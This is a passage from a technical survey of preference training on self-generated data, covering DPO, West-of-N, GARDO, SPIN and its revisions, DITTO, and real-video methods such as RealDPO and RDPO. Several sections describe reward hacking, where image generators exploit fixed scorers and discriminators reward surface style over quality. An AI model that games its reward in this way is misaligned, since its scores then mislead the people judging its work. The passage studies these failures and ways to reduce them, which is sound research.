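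A judge's preferences can also pass into a model through pairs that look harmless. Suppose two phrasings are equally good, but the judge prefers one of them 55% of the time, which is a score difference of 0.2 under the Bradley-Terry model. If the model initially uses both equally often, DPO's ideal solution with $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in both *Self-Rewarding Language Models* and *CREAM*, makes it use the preferred phrasing 88% of the time. A second round with an updated reference model raises this to 98%.

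Someone reading individual pairs would be unlikely to notice a 55–45 split. The same arithmetic applies to any trait that makes an answer slightly more likely to win, such as flattery or a political slant. Counting wins across the whole dataset could reveal the preference, but only if somebody knew which trait to count. Whether the trait would spread to unrelated prompts depends on how the network generalises, which the formula doesn't cover. The labels cause the effect here, and human labellers with the same small preference would cause it too.

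### When the two answers become too alike

Accurate labels don't help much if there is little difference between the answers. The direction of a DPO update for one pair is

$$\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the margin by which the model already favours the chosen answer, relative to the reference model. The last bracket takes the change that would make the chosen answer more probable and subtracts the change that would make the rejected one more probable. If the answers are paraphrases of each other, these changes nearly coincide and the difference is close to zero.

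Wang and colleagues proved a bound of this kind and looked for the effect in a self-rewarding loop with Llama 3.1 8B. Over four rounds, the chosen and rejected answers became more similar in the model's internal representation. The gap between their GPT-4o-mini scores shrank to about a ninth of its initial size, as the rejected answers improved along with the chosen ones.

The paper calls this a collapse of training, which is stronger than its results support. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 kept rising over the four rounds, from 11.0% to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%, but its Arena-Hard score slipped from 9.4 to 8.8 in the last round.

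Their remedy takes the two answers from different versions of the model. The rejected answer usually comes from the original fine-tuned model, which still makes obvious mistakes. This change alone raised the final AlpacaEval win rate to 29.1%. They also trained a temporary next version of the model and used its best answer as the chosen one if it scored higher. With both changes, the win rate reached 29.4% after only two rounds, with roughly the same computation.

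Some of this gain came from longer answers. After correcting for length, the win rate was 19.9% for the ordinary loop and 27.9% for the full method. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the uncorrected win rate rose from 3.4% to 8.2%, but the corrected rate barely changed.

Both loops improved when AutoJ-13B, a separate judging model, replaced the judge, but the loop with answers from different versions remained ahead. This suggests that the choice of answers is a separate cause of the problem. The model or one of its other versions wrote every answer, so restoring the contrast between answers did not require human text.

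### Self-labelled pairs that improved a reward model

West-of-N trains a reward model, rather than a language model, on self-labelled pairs. Pace and colleagues trained a judge on half of a human preference dataset. For each prompt in the other half, they sampled 64 answers from the language model, and the judge picked the best and the worst. They then trained a new reward model on equal numbers of human and self-labelled pairs.

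Training a reward model on half of the human labels plus West-of-N's synthetic preferences worked about as well as training it on all the human labels, and sometimes better. Doubling the human data typically raises a reward model's accuracy by about one percentage point, while West-of-N raised it by up to 2.3 points. Language models trained with the new reward model also improved, according to both GPT-4 and a separate judge trained on held-out human preferences.

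The result depended heavily on the number of answers sampled per prompt. With only two, the judge had to label every pair, including close ones, and the new reward model was worse than the old one. With more answers, the judge could choose pairs that differed greatly in quality, which it was less likely to mislabel. The language model and the judge were the same in both cases, so the source of the answers can't explain the harm. GPT-4's assessments also indicated that labels became more accurate as the number of answers grew.

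A theorem in the paper supports this. If the judge's estimate of the chance that one answer beats another is never off by more than $\epsilon$, then with unlimited samples the chosen pair is in the right order with probability at least $1-2\epsilon$. An error of at most 0.1 gives a probability of at least 80%. The proof assumes that the language model can produce a pair in which one answer is certain to be preferred, so the guarantee doesn't hold if all its answers are about equally good.

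Pace and colleagues repeated the procedure, using each new reward model as the next judge. The gain in accuracy on held-out human pairs shrank, but the reward models got better at picking good answers from the language model's own samples. This difference may be because the human pairs contained answers that the language model would rarely generate. The training data included human labels throughout. The method also improved reward models that had started from AI labels, with larger gains when the initial judge was more accurate.

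### Image models trained against a fixed scorer

The small image loops described earlier retrained a model on selected pictures it had generated. Current image generators are often trained with online reinforcement learning instead, which scores a new batch of generated images for each update. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied this process with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

Their starting point was GRPO, a method that compares images generated from the same prompt. It generates a group of 24 images and converts each score into an advantage:

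$$A_i = \frac{R(x_i) - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Training then makes images with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In one experiment, the reward was how accurately a text-recognition program could read the words in the image. In another, it was GenEval, which checks whether the right objects appear in the right numbers, colours and positions.

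The table shows results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. HPSv3 and PickScore are reward models that estimate human preference, and the training used neither.

| Model | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| GRPO with a penalty, no division by std | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
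| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, GenEval scores rose sharply while estimated image quality and variety fell. The images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. Training with a text-recognition reward had similar effects. He and colleagues attribute this reward hacking to the reward itself. The text-recognition program scores only the words, so it doesn't penalise an ugly picture with readable text. Learned reward models, by contrast, become unreliable on images unlike those they were trained on, and the generator can produce more and more of these as it changes.

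The usual penalty applies to every image, including those with accurate scores, and it slowed learning. GARDO penalizes only the 10% or so of images whose scores look most suspicious. It finds them by comparing each image's rank under the training reward with its rank under two other reward models, Aesthetic and ImageReward. An image that beats 95% of the batch on text recognition but only 30% and 40% on the other two gets a suspicion score of $0.95 - 0.35 = 0.60$.

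GARDO also updates the reference model periodically so that the penalty doesn't hold back later improvements. To preserve variety, it multiplies an image's advantage by the image's distance from the most similar one in the group, but only if the advantage is positive, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual.

He and colleagues found that removing the division by the standard deviation also reduced reward hacking. With that division, two images that score 0.900 and 0.902 receive the same advantages, −1 and 1, as two that score 0.1 and 0.9. Tiny differences in score can therefore produce a strong but meaningless training signal, whereas in DPO, answers that are too similar produce almost no signal.

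GARDO reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. On the GenEval task, HPSv3 and PickScore scores both ended slightly below their original values. The paper also reports Aesthetic and ImageReward as unseen measures, but GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalise, so they are weaker tests of its success.

The same experiments show that repeated training on a model's own images can make rare successes much more common. The researchers trained the model to draw between one and nine objects, then asked it to draw ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 28% after training with GRPO without a penalty and 38% after training with GARDO. Because the original model sometimes succeeded, these results are consistent with the claim that selection can only build on what a model already produces.

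Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, warn that drift can worsen reward hacking if the reference model follows the trained model too closely. Their method still lets the reference model change during training, but penalizes drift from the original pretrained model. They report competitive scores with less reward hacking on preference measures not used in training.

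In the idealised formula for repeated training with a constant reward, the exponent grows every round unless a fixed penalty of strength $\beta_0$ limits it to $r(y)/\beta_0$. With the penalty, an error in the reward still affects the final model, but further rounds can't increase that effect beyond the limit.

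## Does setting human-written text against a model's own text improve language models?

Selecting among a model's own samples cannot favour an answer that the model never gives. Real-positive pairs avoid this limit because a person writes the chosen answer, and the model's own attempt at the same prompt can serve as the rejected one. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a repeated procedure called SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. Members of the same team later adapted SPIN to image generators.

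### How SPIN works

SPIN starts from a model that has already been through SFT, and it reuses the same prompts and answers. In round $t$, the current model $p_t$ writes an answer $y'$ to every prompt $x$. The dataset's own answer $y$ becomes the chosen one and $y'$ the rejected one. Training then looks for a new model $p_\theta$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$$

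The new model replaces the old one and generates the rejected answers for the next round. Since $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$, the training loss is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and the previous round's model as the reference.

Chen and colleagues derive the formula from a two-player game. The main player gives each answer a score $f$ and tries to score dataset answers above the model's. The opponent tries to write answers that earn a high score, with a penalty for moving away from $p_t$. The opponent's best strategy is $p \propto p_t\,e^{f/\lambda}$, which has the same form as DPO's ideal solution. If the main player can only use scores of the form $\lambda \log(p_\theta/p_t)$, the opponent's best strategy is $p_\theta$ itself. One network can therefore fill both roles, and the opponent is updated by copying the main player's new weights.

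### Where training stops

If every round finds the exact minimum, the next model is

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of answers in the dataset. Answers that the model gives too rarely become more common, and those it gives too often become rarer. Once the two distributions match, the fraction equals one and nothing changes. By then, any answer is as likely to turn up on the chosen side as on the rejected side, so no adjustment can lower the average loss.

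Suppose 80% of the dataset's answers to a question express uncertainty, but only 50% of the model's do. With $\lambda = 1$, the model reaches 80% in one round. With $\lambda = 2$, it reaches 67% and then 74%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it would overshoot to more than 99.99% in the first round, then fall almost to zero in the next. Repeated rounds converge only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in the early rounds and 5 in the last, so their early training must have stopped well short of the exact minimum, presumably because they made only two passes over the data per round, at a low learning rate.

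SPIN's stopping point also limits how good the model can get, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A perfectly trained SPIN model reproduces the dataset's answers, good and bad, in their original proportions, so its average quality matches the dataset's. Unlike selection among a model's own samples, SPIN can teach a model answers it hardly ever gives, but it would make a model worse if that model were already better than the dataset.

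SFT has the same ideal end point, because its loss is also lowest when the model matches the data. At the start of a round, SPIN moves the model in the same direction as SFT on average, since the pushes away from the model's own samples cancel out over all the text it could generate. The methods diverge later in the round because SPIN gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates, and keeps pushing the model away from a fixed set of samples after the model has changed. Any advantage over SFT has to come from effects like these, and only experiments can show how large they are.

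### The relation to GANs and inverse reinforcement learning

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces outputs and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The best possible discriminator gives an answer the probability

$$D(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x) + p_t(y \mid x)}$$

of being real. The logarithm of its odds is $\log(p_{\mathrm{data}}/p_t)$, which is also what SPIN's main player learns when $\lambda = 1$, apart from a constant for each prompt. A GAN trains two separate networks against each other, and such training is often unstable and expensive. SPIN needs only one language model, in two successive versions.

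Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, called demonstrations, and then trains a model to maximise it. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends demonstrations for tasks such as open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) compares two ways of using them. SFT minimises the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{data}} \| p_\theta)$, which is large when the model misses a kind of answer the dataset contains, so the model learns to cover every kind in the dataset. Adversarial imitation minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \| p_{\mathrm{data}})$, which is large when the model gives answers the dataset lacks, so the model tends to concentrate on a few safe kinds. Another survey, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*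 (2026), treats SPIN as a form of adversarial imitation.

In all these methods, the reward measures how much more typical an answer is of the dataset than of the model. The methods assume that the dataset's answers are better and do not otherwise measure quality.

### The 2024 experiments

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, which Hugging Face made by fine-tuning the open model Mistral 7B on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 dialogues. They drew 50,000 prompts and their answers from the same dialogues and ran four rounds of training. From the second round on, they also included the previous round's pairs, for a total of 100,000 pairs per round. The table gives the average accuracy on six tests and the individual scores for three of them. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects.

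| Model | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| DPO on 62,000 other pairs | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| SPIN, round 4, then DPO | 64.05 | 37.98 | 60.07 | 59.68 |

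SPIN improved the model using a quarter of the prompts, while further SFT on the full dataset made it slightly worse. From the second round on, SPIN also did better than DPO trained on UltraFeedback pairs that GPT-4 had judged. More passes over the first round's pairs did not help as much as the second round, so the fresh samples evidently helped. The gains shrank each round, from 2.66 points to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19, and more than three quarters of the total gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 in three rounds.

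### Who wrote the "human" answers?

Chen and colleagues call their dataset human-annotated, but they also state that UltraChat's roughly 1.4 million dialogues came from OpenAI's Turbo APIs. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023), which introduced UltraChat, explains that one copy of ChatGPT asked questions as the user and another wrote the replies. A model therefore wrote every chosen answer in the SPIN experiments. One "ground truth" answer, about commuting in Southampton, begins with "I don't have access to current data", a typical chatbot disclaimer.

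In practice, both answers in each pair were sampled from models, and the stronger model's answer was always the chosen one. Olmo 3 similarly pairs a large model with a small one, but here the weaker answers came from the model being trained. The results are evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn from the contrast between ChatGPT's answers and its own. They don't show that human text would work as well. It may be harder to learn from, because a model tends to assign it a lower probability than another chatbot's prose.

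### Two attempts to stabilise SPIN

A team at Nanjing University and Alibaba has since published two revised versions of SPIN, both tested on 50,000 examples from UltraChat200k. In the first paper, *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran SPIN for five rounds on Mistral 7B. The model's average score over ten tests rose from 48.42 to 49.33 in the third round, then fell back to 48.57. They blame the loss function, which depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards. If the model's answer becomes identical to the dataset's, the gap is zero for every possible model, so all of them minimise the loss.

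That explanation holds only if the two answers match word for word. If only their distributions match, two answers to a prompt will usually still differ, and the model already minimises the expected loss. But real training uses a finite set of pairs, often with one dataset answer per prompt. Near the stopping point, chance determines which of two equally good answers is the chosen one. A model that goes on training may memorise these outcomes, which could produce the same decline.

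The team found another problem in its rerun of SPIN. During the first round, the dataset answers became less probable, and the gap grew only because the model's own answers lost probability faster. SPACE therefore treats each answer separately. With $r(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_t(y \mid x)$ and equal numbers of dataset and generated answers, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPACE}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r(y)) + \log \sigma(-r(y'))\big]$$

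The first term falls only if the dataset answer becomes more probable, and the second falls only if the generated answer becomes less probable. If both answers are the same text, the loss is lowest at $r = 0$, so the model doesn't change. The average score rose in every round and reached 52.43 after the fifth. The GSM8K score rose from 37.68% to 46.02%, and the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, rose from 23.63% to 35.90%. Using three generated answers per prompt instead of one led to a higher score after the first round (51.25 against 50.18), but both versions scored 51.83 after three rounds.

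The second revision, T-SPIN, adds a third answer. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, keep the answer $y_0$ that the original model gave before the first round, and they drop the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{T\text{-}SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\alpha\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}\right) + \beta\,\ell\left(\alpha\log\frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

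The second term rewards the model for preferring its current answers to its original ones, a contrast that remains when the current answers are close to the dataset's. Its weight, $\beta$, is 0.1 in the experiments after the first round. The method omits the reference model because SPIN's reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed, whereas generation depends on the probability itself. In nearly half of the pairs examined under SPIN, the dataset answer had the higher reward but the lower probability. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a model that matched the data perfectly would assign the dataset answer a lower probability than its own in half of all pairs.

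T-SPIN raised Zephyr-7B-SFT's average over ten tests from 38.56 to 43.47 in five rounds. With SPIN, the average peaked at 41.14 in the third round and ended at 40.62. T-SPIN without its second term ended at 41.79. Nearly nine tenths of T-SPIN's gain came from GSM8K and IFEval. The IFEval score started at 2.76%, far below what the SPACE experiments recorded for Mistral 7B without instruction tuning, so part of the gain may come from the model adapting to a new prompt format.

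The T-SPIN paper also reverses the SPIN paper's most important comparison. SFT on all 200,000 examples averaged 42.01, above SPIN's best. On GSM8K, which both papers used, further SFT lowered the score of the same kind of starting model from 26.8% to 25.9% in the 2024 experiments but raised it from 25.9% to 42.3% in the 2026 ones. Differences in training details evidently matter more than the choice between SFT and SPIN. With 50,000 examples each, T-SPIN had a modest advantage over SFT, scoring 42.56 after two rounds compared with 40.65 for SFT after two passes.

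Fading gains are common in other kinds of self-play too. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) mostly discusses systems in which a model invents its own tasks, but it also includes results for two mathematics models trained on answers they had labelled themselves. Average scores rose from 37.1 to 40.3 for the smaller model and from 45.3 to 50.6 for the larger by the third round, but further rounds added little or did harm. Yu, Mou and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors in the labels. SPIN has no such labels, so its similar pattern must have another cause.

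The same paper gives evidence that starting with outside examples can widen a model's coverage beyond what the examples contain, at least for questions. The researchers had models write 1,000 questions each and estimated how many distinct kinds of question each set contained. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4 was 12.0 when it started with no examples. The best way of using 175 seed instructions gave 29.1, compared with 20.0 for the seeds themselves.

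### Learning from a handful of demonstrations

SPIN needs thousands of example answers, which one person can't supply. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method meant to teach a model one person's way of writing from fewer than ten examples. DITTO begins with a brief round of SFT on those examples. The model then writes several answers to each prompt, and DITTO ranks the person's answer above all of them. It also ranks answers from later versions of the model above answers from earlier ones.

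In each DITTO batch, 70% of the pairs set a demonstration against the current model's answer, and 20% set one against an earlier version's answer. The last 10% compare answers from two versions of the model, with the later version's answer marked as preferred. The model is then trained on these pairs with DPO. Unlike SPIN, DITTO keeps the SFT model as the reference throughout. The team found that the fixed reference and the comparisons between versions were both important with so little data. Later versions are not guaranteed to write better, although in practice they tended to.

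On writing by particular authors, such as blog posts and emails, DITTO with Mistral 7B had an average win rate 11 percentage points higher than SFT, 20.2 points higher than SPIN and 33.4 points higher than prompting with examples. In a study with 16 people, each participant edited emails by GPT-4 into the form they wanted, and the edited emails served as demonstrations. DITTO beat SFT by 12 points and the participants' own prompts by 27.9 points. The pairs in this study are human-verified rather than real-positive because people edited a model's text.

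Shaikh and colleagues also argue that DITTO can surpass the person who supplied the examples. With $\pi^*$ as the ideal model, $\hat\pi$ as the trained one and $J$ as reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference model, their condition for this is

$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{demo}}[r] > \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

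But $J(\pi^*)$ exceeds $J(\hat\pi)$ by $\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi \| \pi^*)$. Substituting this into the condition gives $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] > \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{demo}}[r]$, which is the lemma's conclusion. The lemma therefore gives no independent reason to expect the model to do better than its teacher. It is also hard to reconcile with the assumption behind the labels, that no model earns more reward on average than the expert.

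### Does the model learn quality or origin?

Human and generated answers differ in length, tone and formatting as well as in quality, so a method that rewards whatever distinguishes human text may largely be rewarding surface features. Sun and van der Schaar describe this as a form of reward hacking, in which a reward model trained on demonstrations and the language model's own samples learns to recognise whether a human or the model wrote the text.

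A small calculation shows how badly this can distort the reward. Suppose 80% of human answers and 60% of the model's are correct, and the model ends 90% of its answers with "I hope this helps", while people do so only 2% of the time. Assume the phrase and correctness are independent. The ideal discriminator scores a feature by the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in human text to its frequency in the model's text.

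| Answer | Score for correctness | Score for phrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the phrase | 0.29 | −3.81 | −3.52 |
| Wrong, without the phrase | −0.69 | 2.28 | 1.59 |

The wrong answer scores much higher. In principle, a model that matched the data exactly would also be right 80% of the time, but the phrase dominates early training. Once it separates a pair by a margin of 3, the weight on that pair falls from 0.50 to 0.05, so the pair then does little to correct the model's facts. Sampling again from the new model helps, because a habit the model has dropped no longer distinguishes its samples from the human text. This supports SPIN's repeated rounds, provided they continue until quality is the main remaining difference.

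None of the main experiments on SPIN, SPACE or T-SPIN tests the objection directly, for example by using chosen answers that differ from the model's in style but are no better. The gains on GSM8K count against the strongest version of the objection, since changing the tone of a wrong answer doesn't correct it, although the required answer format could account for some of the improvement. One of SPIN's published examples is evidence for the objection. When asked about the economy of the English town of Horsham, the third-round model had learned to open with the dataset's disclaimer about lacking recent data, but it then gave precise growth forecasts. Those forecasts aren't in the dataset's answer, which only told the user where to look.

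Spreadsheet formulas are a clearer case because a computer can run them. `SUM(A1:A5)` and `A1+A2+A3+A4+A5` both correctly add five cells. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) reports that ordinary SPIN fails on spreadsheet formulas because it penalises a correct formula for differing from the dataset's. The paper proposes running the model's formula and the dataset's, then using the results to separate errors from differences of style.

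Most writing has no such check, and a general-purpose judge may not be much better at ignoring style. Yu and colleagues tested judges on 150 pairs in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. GPT-5.1 chose correctly 54% of the time, close to guessing, and DeepSeek-V3.2 36%. With written criteria for each task, both reached 75%. SPIN labels every answer by its source, without applying any criteria.

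One response is to draw both answers from the same kind of model, as Sun and van der Schaar do, so that authorship reveals little about which answer is preferred. A model's answers from before and after fine-tuning on demonstrations would form such a pair. Sun and van der Schaar report strong results on public data about helpful and harmless replies. The second term of T-SPIN's loss likewise compares two versions of one model. The drawback is that the chosen answers are again model samples, so they can carry over from the human text only what the model learned in fine-tuning.

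*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the discriminator to a few interpretable features of each response. The resulting reward improved both a base model and one that had already been through SFT. People can inspect this reward and remove a feature that only reveals whether a human or the model wrote the response, but the method can't reward a good quality that no feature describes.

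Developers can also have the model rewrite a human answer in its own style while keeping the content. This removes many clues to the answer's origin but may introduce mistakes. The Index SLM team went further and replaced human-written refusals with the model's own.

Chosen and rejected texts match most closely when one is a small edit of the other. If a person corrects one sentence in a model's draft and the original draft is the rejected answer, the two texts differ only in that sentence. DITTO's email study came close to this, but it took the rejected answers from the model in training instead of using GPT-4's unedited drafts, so the chosen and rejected texts still came from different sources. This matters less for DITTO than for SPIN, because DITTO's purpose was to learn a person's style. When the purpose is accuracy, an edited draft paired with its original gives a much clearer signal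 than two texts by different writers.

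## Can real photographs and video serve as the preferred side, and does it help?

A program can easily make a pair of images that differ only in one area by repainting part of a photograph and using the original as the chosen image. Other methods use recorded video as the chosen side and pair it with a model's own clips, or with the model's restoration of a recording mixed with noise. Models trained in these ways usually scored higher than before, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the chosen images being real, because most of the experiments also changed the loss, the selection of images or the amount of training.

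### DPO for models that remove noise

Most image and video generators are diffusion models. Training mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to make a noisy image $x_t$, where a larger $t$ means more noise. The model learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$ and the prompt. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time.

DPO compares an answer's probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model. A language model can calculate these by multiplying the probabilities of successive pieces of text. For a diffusion model the calculation is impractical, because countless denoising paths could end in the same image. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced, uses the error in predicting the noise instead. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViPO*, a paper on large preference datasets for images and video,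 give an approximation equivalent to

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x_0)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)} \approx -\omega_t\, d(x), \qquad d(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t)\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the noise predictions of the trained and reference models, and $\omega_t$ is a positive weight that depends on the noise level. If the trained model predicts the noise in an image more accurately than the reference model does, $d$ is negative and the image counts as having become more probable. With $x^w$ as the chosen image and $x^l$ as the rejected one, the DPO loss becomes

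$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Diffusion\text{-}DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\,\omega_t\,\big(d(x^w) - d(x^l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The loss starts at 0.693, as in ordinary DPO. Suppose $\beta\omega_t = 1{,}000$ and the reference model's error is 0.200 on each image. If training lowers the error on the chosen image to 0.199 and raises it on the rejected one to 0.201, the loss falls to 0.127. Differences in error are this small in practice, so researchers often set $\beta$ in the thousands.

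As with language models, the loss can fall while both images become less probable. If the model gets worse at denoising both, with errors rising to 0.205 on the chosen image and 0.210 on the rejected one, the loss still drops to 0.007. Using a photograph as the chosen image therefore doesn't guarantee that the model moves towards photographs. Some of the video methods add an SFT term that grows with the error on the real footage.

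### Recorded clips against the model's own

RealDPO, a method by Cheng and colleagues, takes its preferred videos from RealAction-5K, a dataset of everyday human actions. The researchers collected clips from Pexels, a stock-footage site. They used Qwen2-VL, a model that interprets video, to remove poor or irrelevant clips, had people check the rest, and used another model to write the captions. CogVideoX-5B, the generator they wanted to improve, then made three videos for each caption from different starting noise, and these became the rejected side.

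The loss is the same as Diffusion-DPO's, except that it measures the error in the network's estimate of the clean video instead of its estimate of the noise. The reference model slowly moves toward the trained one. At each update, its new weights are 99.6% its old weights and 0.4% the trained model's. This loosens the limit on how far the trained model can drift from where it started.

Ten testers judged videos for 18 test cases. Two of the compared methods rely on reward models. LiFT gives more weight to training videos with higher scores, and VideoAlign applies ordinary DPO to generated pairs. The last column gives dynamic degree, an automatic measure of how many videos contain substantial movement.

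| Method | Overall quality | Motion quality | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.6 | 65.6 | 55.6 |
| SFT | 58.2 | 59.1 | 66.7 |
| LiFT | 67.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| VideoAlign | 61.0 | 57.2 | 50.0 |
| RealDPO | 73.3 | 71.0 | 55.6 |

The paper calls the testers' figures win rates, but win rates among five methods would average 50, and the overall scores average 65. Its appendix describes ratings from 1 to 5, and the figures are consistent with 180 such ratings, expressed as a percentage of the maximum score. On that reading, RealDPO scored 3.67 out of 5, about 0.4 points above the base model's 3.28, and VideoAlign scored 3.05. The ratings cover a small set of scenes.

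The SFT result is surprising because testers rated the videos worse than the base model's after fine-tuning on carefully chosen footage. In two other video experiments, SFT on real footage gave a small improvement. A poorly tuned SFT run would exaggerate RealDPO's advantage over it. LiFT scored slightly higher than the base model, which complicates the claim that reward models misdirect training.

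Automated scores were mixed. When Qwen2-VL answered questions about the test videos, RealDPO scored highest on the appearance of people, at 94.1% against 91.9% for the base model. On motion quality it scored 91.7%, behind LiFT and VideoAlign at 92.0%. On a broader set of prompts from VBench, a standard suite for video generators, its motion score was slightly below the base model's (89.5% against 89.9%). Cheng and colleagues argue that automatic judges assess human movement poorly, so these results are weak evidence for or against RealDPO. The dynamic-degree figures are also weak evidence, because they come from only 18 cases and a single case changes the score by 5.6 points.

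LiFT and VideoAlign both scored below the base model on dynamic degree, and *DenseDPO*, by Wu, Kag and colleagues, describes a plausible reason. Two videos generated from independent noise often differ in how much happens in them. One may be almost still but clean, while the other shows the requested action with distorted limbs. Annotators tend to pick the clean one, and DPO then teaches the model to produce less motion. Such training substantially reduced motion in the paper's preliminary experiments. A recorded clip can show vigorous movement without distorted limbs, so it avoids this trade-off.

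### Letting the model finish real footage

Recordings also differ from generated clips in camera, compression and visual style, and a model can lower the DPO loss by learning any of these differences. RDPO (Real Data Preference Optimization) tries to keep the physics of a recording while giving both videos the model's own style. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RDPO*, build each pair as follows:

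1. The program adds the full amount of noise to a real video, and the model denoises it over all 50 steps. Almost nothing of the recording survives, so the result is close to an ordinary generated video. This is the rejected side.
2. It adds less noise to the same recording several times, and keeps the noisy version closest to what the model's own video looked like at that stage.
3. The model denoises this version over the remaining steps, 42 in the first round of training. The result is the chosen side.

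If the steps are evenly spaced, the starting point for the chosen video is 16% recording and 84% noise. That is enough of the recording to guide the broad movement, but the model still generates every frame. RDPO's pairs are therefore not real-positive pairs, because a model produced both videos.

No person labels the pairs, so the method relies on the guided video usually being more physically plausible. When Qian and colleagues asked people to check the automatic labels, people agreed with them more often for videos made with fewer denoising steps, because more of the recording remained. Yet in the first round, training worked better with 42 steps than with fewer, perhaps because the chosen videos made with fewer steps were too far from what the model could produce. The best number of steps fell after that round, and the researchers used 40 in the second.

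The method was tested on LTX-Video, a 2-billion-parameter model, using 8,000 automatic pairs per round. Physics-IQ measures physical realism in areas such as solid mechanics, fluids and optics, and the VBench total measures general video quality.

| Training | Physics-IQ | VBench total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.40 | 85.35 |
| SFT on real video | 24.63 | 85.49 |
| DPO on 1,000 human-labelled pairs | 24.70 | 85.44 |
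| RDPO pairs alone | 24.71 | 85.54 |
| RDPO pairs with SFT | 25.21 | 85.63 |
| RDPO with SFT, plus human-labelled pairs | 25.25 | 85.68 |
| RDPO pairs with SFT, three rounds | 25.66 | 85.89 |

Without SFT on real video, 8,000 automatic pairs and 1,000 human-labelled pairs gave practically the same result. The paper presents automatic pairs as better than human labels, at 25.21 versus 24.70, but the higher score includes that SFT. Each human label evidently contributed more than each automatic pair, though labelling took about ten times as long as generating all the automatic pairs. Adding human-labelled pairs to RDPO raised Physics-IQ by only 0.04, which gives little support to the paper's conclusion that the two sources complement each other.

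The Physics-IQ gains are all small, and the table does not show how much scores vary between training runs. The steady rise over three rounds is some evidence that the gains are not due to chance. Human evaluators also preferred the RDPO version of a 10-billion-parameter model from the online retailer Shopee, most clearly for physical consistency. That test compared it only with the untrained version, so SFT alone might have produced part of the improvement.

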